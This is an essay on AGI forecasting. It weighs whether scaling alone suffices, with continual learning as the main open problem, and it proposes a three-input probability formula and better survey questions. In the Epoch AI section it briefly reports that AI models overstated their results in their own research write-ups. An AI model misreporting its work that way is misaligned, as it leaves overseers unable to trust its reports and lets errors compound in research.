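- Each weight gets its own step size, which the system learns. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would leave them almost unchanged.
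- The network keeps adding new units with random weights, and training tests whether they are useful. This gives it fresh material to learn with.

Javed says developers couldn't add these algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while it acquired its knowledge. This could be considered either engineering or a new method. The model would have a different learning rule, but it would still be a neural network trained with huge computing power, so anyone who regards the reasoning models of 2024 as a routine improvement might see this the same way. Sutton hopes to have the approach working within a couple of years.

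### Sutskever's and Marcus's doubts

Sutskever's main worry is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because developers collect every problem they can find, generate more and train the models on them all. By this analogy, adding training environments would give models more practice without making them generalise like the second student.

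He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He also thinks the word "AGI" has misled people. By its usual standard, he argues, a human isn't an AGI, since people lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would aim for something like a brilliant 15-year-old, whom an employer could send off to become a programmer or a doctor.

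Current methods did not peter out in the following year, as the mathematical results below show. These results don't refute Sutskever, because he gave no date and had predicted continued improvement that would fall short of human-like learning. His own company, SSI, is also scaling up. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian-language report from July 2026, says that an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia will let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Sutskever said SSI's work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (26 August 2026) suggested that the company's first product might be near, but a rumoured launch isn't evidence about how a model learns.

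Gary Marcus has doubted scaling for longer. His answer to the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of a 2022 exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, was "Probably so". He expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and he usually proposes explicit symbols and rules. A language model that learned continually therefore might not satisfy him, but a system with the right symbolic parts could, even if its weights stayed fixed. His objection is also the easiest for companies to accommodate, because they can add a proof checker or hand-written control code to a language model without slowing their spending on scale. By his account, Anthropic did so with Claude Code.

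### How long would a new method take to find?

In his 2026 essay "New Paradigms Won't Save You", Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, grants the sceptics' premise for the sake of argument. Suppose AGI does need a discovery as important as the transformer, which dates from 2017. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

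s/(t + s)

With t = 9, the chance reaches 50% after nine years and 25% after three. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that even a convinced sceptic should see a 25% chance of the necessary breakthrough within three to five years. He adds that it would spread quickly, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers.

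Astral Codex Ten's readers debated the arithmetic. One complained that it was a statistical argument from a single data point. Another found it odd that the expected wait grows with every year in which nothing happens. A third compared it to looking for a rare item in a video game, where the longer a player has searched without finding the item, the rarer it probably is. The second reader accepted this for cases of complete ignorance, but replied that AI's earlier breakthroughs are further evidence and that the gaps between them have been shrinking.

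Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how uncertain the method is. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the same formula would have given an even chance of another landmark by 1985, but the next one on the list is from 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the gap doesn't refute it, but it does show how wide a range of dates a median of nine years allows. Someone who counted the reasoning models of 2024 as a new paradigm would start with t = 2 and get an even chance of another within two years. The formula also estimates only when the next major discovery will come, not whether it will be the one that continual learning needs.

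His second argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's law, is that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing alternatives, and then progress would resume. This account of incentives is plausible, but his prediction depends on one of the alternatives working at full size, and the published prototypes for continual learning are tiny compared with the leading models.

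Alexander's essay is about when AGI will arrive, so it doesn't defend scaling alone. If he is right, the 76% of AAAI's respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI could be correct, and AGI could still arrive about as early as the optimists expect.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem mainly by using extra computing power to work out the answer. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for a single agent. Partway through, OpenAI switched to a better-trained model, which added a second kind of scaling.

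Other major proofs followed within weeks:

- **Local smoothing.** In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved this 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day.
- **3SUM and shortest paths.** Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened.
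- **VP ≠ VNP.** On 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this statement about the limits of efficient calculation, open since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions.

These results count against the idea that scaling has stopped producing new abilities. They also raise doubts about a supporting claim Byrnes made in the discussion of his essay, that language models had not been coming up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics. Solving a famous problem doesn't by itself prove that they now do, since a proof may combine existing techniques in a new way. The origin of the approach in the Navier–Stokes case is also disputed. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having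 seen. If he is right, the agents came up with less of the approach themselves.

Success in mathematics transfers poorly to learning on the job because mathematics has proof checkers, which make huge numbers of attempts worthwhile. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, and the checker will find a correct one. Now suppose an assistant writes 10,000 versions of a client's report, ten of them excellent. The client won't read them all, and no program can pick out the ten, so the assistant has to learn what she likes from a few reactions, some of them ambiguous.

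Sutton makes a related point about planning. In mathematics or Go, a system knows exactly what each move does, so it can explore the consequences without acting. Elsewhere, it must first learn a model of how things behave. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he could think of no AI system that learns such a model and then plans with it, though he admitted there might be one. Mathematicians also don't need the agents to remember anything, because they can keep a finished proof and switch the agents off. An employee, however, is valuable partly because they get better at the job over time.

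### Could AI do the research that finds the missing method?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI will speed up the search for continual learning. In June 2025, Patel estimated that AI would probably not learn on the job as people do until 2032. Kokotajlo replied that once AI systems surpass the best human programmers, they will speed up the discovery of better algorithms and then take over AI research entirely. He expected innovations that seem likely to arrive in 2032 to come later in the same year that AI surpasses those programmers. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028.

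The commenter who debated Byrnes thought the AI systems doing the research might not need to be continual learners themselves, because pre-training already covers statistics, machine learning and the other relevant fields, and AI research still has many easy discoveries left. Such a system might find a better learning rule even if it could never invent linear algebra.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method,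 so their results reflect memory as well as research ability.

The experiment tested only one method on a modest budget. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and nobody knows how Epoch's models would have done with a similar budget. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is more worrying for Kokotajlo's argument. A proof checker automatically rejects false claims, but a research programme that relies on its own reports could build on an error for months.

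By contrast, METR judged in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the rough doubling in the models' rate of improvement. Both findings can be true, because AI can greatly speed up coding, experiments and the tuning of known methods before it can invent a good new method.

How much this speed-up matters depends on whether it extends to inventions. Suppose continual learning would otherwise take six more years of research. It would take three years at double speed, and between two and about four and a half years across METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI speeds up only routine work and people have to come up with the missing idea, AI could save much less time.

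Success of this kind wouldn't count as scaling alone under the definition used here, because the resulting AGI would depend on a new kind of method. Yet the companies would only have needed to keep scaling, because the scaled-up systems would have found the new method. A survey respondent who expects this could answer that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI, because a new method is necessary, or that it is likely to, because scaling will produce the method. The usual survey questions capture this possibility less well than the other two.

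### Predictions with dates

Some people have made predictions specific enough to check, at least roughly. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic made the boldest one in December 2025, when he said that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

| Who | When | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Not due |
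| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance of the same by the end of 2028 | Not due |
| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | October 2025 | About a decade to fix the weaknesses of AI agents, including the lack of continual learning | Not due |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Solved satisfactorily in 2026 | Less than a month left; not met if weights must change |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Solved mainly through skills and context, and clearly so within the year | Nearly due; disputed |

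*AI 2027* also sets a near-term deadline. In its scenario, the leading company trains its best model almost continuously by early 2027 and updates the weights every day. No company is known to do this with a leading model, but one could do it internally for some time before outsiders found out.

Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because he didn't define "satisfying". Leading models still don't gain lasting skills by changing their weights as customers use them, so he will be wrong by Patel's narrow definition unless that changes in the next few weeks. Someone who counts notes and long contexts as learning could argue that he was right, citing Astra's results on unfamiliar games. But Astra's learning ended with each run, and nobody has shown that an assistant with notes keeps improving at a real job for six months.

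Amodei and Hassabis have been less specific about timing. Amodei said the problem is easier than it seems but gave no deadline. By early 2026 he was suggesting longer context windows as a possible solution. Byrnes objects that this addresses losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. Hassabis put the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at roughly 50%, but didn't say when they might be found.

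Karpathy's estimate of "a decade" sounds more pessimistic than his remark, reported by Transformer, that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. They could both be true if each paper takes a couple of years. If AI research is now moving twice as fast, and the speed-up applies to big papers as well as routine work, those papers would take about half as long.

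## Turning the survey answers into a forecast

AAAI found that 76% of respondents thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. This is the share of respondents who doubt scaling, though it is often misread as a 76% chance that scaling will fail. It would be the same whether the doubters gave scaling a 40% chance or a 1% chance. If ten weather forecasters each put the chance of rain at 30%, all ten think rain is unlikely, but it may well rain.

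A probability depends on what each person would have answered in numbers, which AAAI didn't ask. These invented cases all fit the 76%:

| Chance given by the 76% who doubt scaling | Chance given by the other 24% | Average chance that scaling works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 90% | 52% |

Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem if the question is about other people's opinions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal imagines a panelist who gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance. The panelist thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't. By those estimates, the panel has a 36% chance of announcing rapid progress (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), compared with the panelist's 23% for rapid progress itself. LEAP's later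 80% for AGI may differ from the panelists' own estimates in the same way.

### A formula with three inputs

A forecast of AGI by a given year, T, has to include the chance that somebody finds whatever scaling lacks:

P(AGI by T) = s + (1 − s) × m × f

- s is the chance that AGI arrives by year T through scaling alone.
- m is the chance that, if it doesn't, researchers find the missing methods by then.
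- f is the chance that, if they find those methods, AGI also follows by year T.

AAAI's survey is evidence only about s, and it sets no more than a ceiling because the question had no date. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of ever producing AGI can't give it more than 30% by 2040. If half of that chance falls before 2040, s is 0.15. Suppose also that m is 0.4 and f is 0.5. All three inputs are illustrative. The result for 2040 is:

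0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32

So a person who thinks scaling alone will probably fail could still give AGI a 32% chance by 2040, and more than half of that 32% comes from cases where scaling alone was not enough. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Result if it rises by 0.1 | Result if it halves | Result if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
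| s | 0.15 | 40% | 26% | 44% |
| m | 0.4 | 36% | 24% | 49% |
| f | 0.5 | 35% | 24% | 49% |

Per percentage point, s affects the forecast most. An extra point on s raises it by almost a full point, while an extra point on m matters only if scaling alone falls short and AGI then follows in time. But people are probably less sure about m. Varying s from 0.05 to 0.3 moves the forecast from 24% to 44%, while varying m from 0.1 to 0.8 moves it from 19% to 49%. For someone whose uncertainty spans these ranges, better evidence about m would be more useful than better evidence about s, even though much of the public argument is about s.

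### Comparison with LEAP

LEAP's medians imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 (80% × 25%). With m and f as above, the formula gives 20% only if s is zero. But LEAP's strict definition of AGI should lower all three inputs. For example, s = 0.07, m = 0.35 and f = 0.4 also give 20%.

The 20% is itself approximate, because the product of two medians is not always the median of the products. Take three invented experts:

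| | AGI this century | By 2039, if this century | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Expert B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Expert C | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 10% |

Multiplying the medians gives 20%, twice the true median of 10%. This shortcut would be exact if the experts who were most confident that AGI would arrive also expected it soonest. The Forecasting Research Institute could calculate the correct figure for its panel by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

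### Expecting AGI soon without trusting scaling alone

Someone who puts s at only 0.05 for 2040, but m and f at 0.8 each, gets a 66% chance of AGI by then, even though the AAAI survey would have counted this person among those who doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI.

Demis Hassabis holds a similar combination of views, though he is less doubtful about scaling. He told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows and long-term planning. Yet he now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and that by May 2026 he was suggesting a date around 2030. His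 optimism makes sense only if he expects any missing breakthroughs to come soon and AGI to follow quickly.

Sceptics doubt this. They point out that Hassabis doesn't seem sure his list is complete, and that researchers have worked on some of the problems for decades. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into smaller ones, go back to the early 1990s. Hassabis also admits that he uses urgent language partly to make governments take AI seriously.

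But how long a problem has gone unsolved can be a poor guide to how much longer it will take. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054 (described in Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor would put AGI between late 2028 and about 2035, though a pattern in short-range predictions may not hold for something as large as AGI.

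### Why long lists of steps mislead

Some sceptics suggest asking people to forecast each missing ability separately: continual learning, world models, reasoning, planning and the creation of new ideas. They guess that most people would then give later dates for AGI. This is plausible, because people answering a single question about AGI can overlook how much has to go right. In a passage reprinted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of one step and adjust too little. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is about 35%.

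The same arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely. Suppose AGI needs five missing abilities, each with an independent 70% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance of getting all five is then 0.7^5, or 17%. With ten abilities it is 3%. A forecaster can lower m just by dividing one ability into two.

Abilities may also arrive together, because one discovery could supply several of them. Suppose there is an even chance that research goes well, in which case each ability has a 95% chance, and otherwise each has a 45% chance. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of getting all five is now:

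0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.45^5 = 0.40

Raising m from 0.17 to 0.40 increases the forecast for 2040 from 22% to 32%, without a higher estimate for any single ability.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example from politics in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and put his chance of clearing them all at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Trump's early success was evidence that Silver had underestimated him, so the later hurdles should have looked easier too. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough for this when the early successes are only imagined. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities and forget that there may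 be a way around a step.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss a forecast without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into steps all the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. A step belongs in the product only if AGI requires it, and whether AGI requires continual learning depends on the definition of AGI.

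Listing alternatives can cause the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Seven independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each would give a 52% chance that at least one works. If the routes all depended on the same uncertain idea, that chance could be close to 10%. Adding a separate term to the formula for AI systems that discover the missing method would count those discoveries twice, because m already includes them.

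### How AI research links the inputs

If scaled-up AI systems speed up AI research, the three inputs rise and fall together. Suppose scaling alone does not reach AGI by 2040 but has an even chance of producing AI systems that are excellent at AI research along the way. If it does, the chance of finding the missing methods is 0.6 and the chance that AGI then follows is 0.7. If it doesn't, the chances are 0.2 and 0.3.

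Averaging the two cases gives m = 0.4, but f has to be weighted by how likely the missing methods are to be found in each case. They are three times as likely to be found if AI researchers are excellent, and AGI is also more likely to follow in that case. The average of the two products is (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3)/2 = 0.24, so f = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. This gives a forecast of 35%, compared with 32% using the simple average of f, 0.5.

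The link matters more when a forecaster updates on new evidence. A forecaster who raises s from 0.15 to 0.25 after a run of impressive results, and changes nothing else, gets a forecast of 40%. If the results also show that AI is getting better at research, m should rise too. Raising m to 0.5 brings the forecast to 44%.

AI forecasting programs may not yet help much in choosing m and f. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But m and f both answer questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and such programs did significantly worse on those when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement.

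### When to change the inputs

| Input | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| s | Training on checkable tasks also improves work that no program can check, such as months of work for one client | Developers keep adding computing power, but this kind of work stops improving |
| m | A model of leading size gains lasting skills from use without losing old ones, or AI invents training methods as good as people's | Methods that work in small models keep failing in large ones |
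| f | Leading developers adopt a new method within months | Cost, safety testing or regulation keeps a working method out of products for years |

Recent results favour a higher s than a careful forecaster would have chosen in early 2025. Todd argued then that pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computing power for answering and better agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The forecast was too low partly because Todd had treated small early gains as unimportant, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But mathematics is easy to check, so these scores are weaker evidence about the jobs on which s mostly depends.

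A failed prediction about continual learning should usually lower m only slightly. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast, made with about 75% confidence, that a small model as capable as GPT-4 would be constantly learning and updating its weights before February 2026. The published prototypes still fall well short of that. Suppose that, even if the missing methods are going to arrive by 2040, such a model had only a 10% chance of appearing so early, and that otherwise it had none. Its absence then lowers m from 0.4 to:

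0.4 × 0.9/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.375

The forecast for 2040 drops from 32% to 31%. The failure says more about the forecaster's confidence than about the prospects for continual learning.

### A better survey question

TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* paraphrases AAAI's scaling question as one about adding more computing power and data to current models, which sounds narrower than the original. A better survey would define its terms before asking anything:

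- **AGI** is an AI system on the market that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in most office occupations. It does them as well as the median professional did in 2025, for no more than that person's pay. It may use tools and stored notes.
- **Scaling** means more computing power, data or model size in pre-training, reinforcement learning or answering, plus routine improvements such as cleaner data and longer context windows. A new way for released models to learn by changing their weights does not count as scaling, even if an AI system invents it.

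It would then ask for percentages:

1. What is the chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2040?
2. What is the chance that AGI will exist by then through scaling alone?
3. If scaling alone has not produced AGI by then, what is the chance that people or AI systems will have found the missing methods?
4. If they have found them, what is the chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2040?
5. What is the chance that AGI is impossible unless the system can gain lasting new abilities after release?

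Questions 2 to 4 supply s, m and f, so the organisers can calculate a forecast for each person and compare it with the answer to question 1. If the two differ greatly, the person should reconsider their answers. Question 5 is separate because someone can doubt scaling for reasons unrelated to continual learning.

The questions ask what respondents themselves believe, as titotal recommends. Organisers who want to reward accuracy before 2040 could add a separate question asking respondents to predict how the panel will vote in a few years. They should also keep the wording short. LEAP's question about rapid progress was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

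Half of the respondents, chosen at random, could answer question 1 first, and the other half last. If the second group gave AGI a lower chance, the sceptics would be right that breaking the problem into parts makes people expect AGI later. No one would know which group had the better forecast until 2040.
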